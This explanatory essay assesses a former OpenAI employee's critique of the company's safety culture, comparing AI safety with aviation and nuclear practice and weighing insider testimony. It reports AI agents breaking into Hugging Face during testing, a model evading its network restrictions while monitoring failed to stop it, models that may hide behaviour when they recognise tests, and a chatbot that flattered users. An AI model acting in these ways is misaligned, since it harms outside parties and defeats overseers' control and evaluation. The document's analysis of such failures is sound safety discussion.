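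The first part of the argument depends on how fast safeguards reduce the chance of a serious failure and how fast the damage from a failure grows. If the chance halves with each generation of models but the damage triples, expected damage rises by half each time and is about 7.6 times as high after five generations. If the damage instead grows by only half per generation, expected damage falls by a quarter each time. Nobody has measured either rate. Two incidents don't establish a trend, though the agents that broke into another company in 2026 were a more serious failure than the chatbot that flattered its users in 2025.

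The argument is strongest for harm that a company can't undo. If each release had a 2% chance of causing such harm, a company that made 20 releases would have about a one in three chance of causing it at least once, and whatever the company learned would come too late to prevent it.

Robinson's main example doesn't perfectly fit his criticism of early product releases, because the agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. But staff showed the same habits in the lab, where they resumed testing within two days of a serious alert. According to ifanr, Robinson also pointed out that a model in training got around its network restrictions after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, as it was designed to.

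He blamed the culture of AI companies more than any rule. He wanted them to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error could not cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He also called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much more capable models, partly because current ones may recognise a test and hide how they would otherwise behave.

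Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed improvements, including tighter security in testing, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which supports part of his reply. But Pusateri didn't dispute Robinson's description of how staff worked, and a company that stops for emergencies can still be careless the rest of the time.

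### Whether nuclear power and aviation are good models

The comparison with nuclear power and aviation is persuasive about how to organise safety work. In both industries, people who aren't responsible for the schedule can stop an operation, and staff have to report small failures before they become large ones. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. AI companies could adopt something similar without new science. An employee who opened the wrong email and reported it within minutes, as Wang says she did, would have less to fear under such a system.

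It is weaker on technical reliability. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, so they can calculate the benefit of adding a spare. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all three will fail only once in 1,000 times. But if a single cause also disables all three one time in 50, the combined failure rate is about 2.1%, or 21 times as high, and adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind barely changes it.

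AI safeguards seem prone to failing together from a common cause. In the test that led to the breach of Hugging Face, several of OpenAI's usual protections were off at once. A model that recognises tests could likewise defeat several evaluations at once. Nobody can yet calculate the reliability of a set of AI safeguards as engineers can for a reactor's cooling system, so copying only the layered design would give false confidence.

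Aviation and nuclear power also relied on trial and error. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators ordered changes. American nuclear operators created their main system for inspecting one another after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Both industries could learn this way because the harm from each accident was limited, so Robinson's argument needs the premise that the harm from an AI failure might not be. Quick correction is still reasonable for a flattering chatbot, which OpenAI can withdraw in a day, provided someone is looking for the harm.

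Moving slowly also has drawbacks. A useful medical model released two years late helps nobody during those two years, and a single careful company may lose its place to careless ones. Airlines face less of this problem because the law makes their competitors follow similar rules. Robinson seems to have recognised this, since he concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company.

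### How much weight insider accounts deserve

The number of alarmed resignations is poor evidence by itself, and what the employees saw matters much more. Suppose that even at a careful company with 5,000 employees, one in 1,000 decides each year that the company is reckless and says so publicly. That would still produce five such statements a year.

| Witness | Saw first-hand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
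| Leike | Arguments with leaders and refusals of compute | Joined a competitor within weeks |
| Saunders | The company's access controls | Left before most of the events in dispute |
| Adler | Misuse of OpenAI's technology in 2021 | No access to the 2025 safeguards |
| Sharma | Safeguards research at Anthropic | Named no particular decision |
| Robinson | Preparation of 12 safety reports | Described a culture more than a specific launch |

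People who leave are more critical on average than those who stay, but staying doesn't make someone neutral. Current staff depend on the company for their pay, and some may stay because they hope to reform the company. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that Leike, in his last message to OpenAI employees, told them they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. Robinson stayed for more than two years after that, and wrote that he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, much less make them. His account of trying to change the company from inside is useful evidence about why such reform is slow.

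Money can bias a witness in either direction. ifanr reported that some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that former staff disclose how much equity they hold, while others suspected that talk of dangerous AI was marketing for OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Former employees who still own equity usually lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value, so criticizing it goes against their financial interest. But wealth also makes it easier to speak, so outsiders may hear mostly from people who had time to get rich. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said that the decision to speak was his alone. Paying for publicity doesn't make his account false, but it would be reasonable to ask him and other witnesses to disclose any remaining equity.

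Personal endorsements are weaker evidence that an account is accurate. J. Nathan Matias, who knows Robinson, called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he had met (Matias (2026)). This is a reason to think Robinson was sincere, but it isn't evidence that he was right about nuclear plants.

Confidentiality makes honest accounts vaguer. Former staff can usually describe a mood or repeat what is already public, but they can't publish the test result that worried them. An account that lacks detail may therefore still reflect a real problem, but readers have to reserve judgement about a particular launch until someone entitled to see the records has checked them.

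Documents have settled more of these disputes than judgments of character have. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval, and the company denied part of his account before confirming it. The exit agreements came to light in a similar way, first through a few people willing to describe them and then through signed documents. No comparable document has yet appeared for the three dismissals, and one may never appear for Robinson's claims about culture. But the safety reports he oversaw exist, as do internal records of when each test finished and who read the results. An auditor with access to these could establish whether launches outpaced the checks without having to decide whether to trust Robinson or OpenAI.
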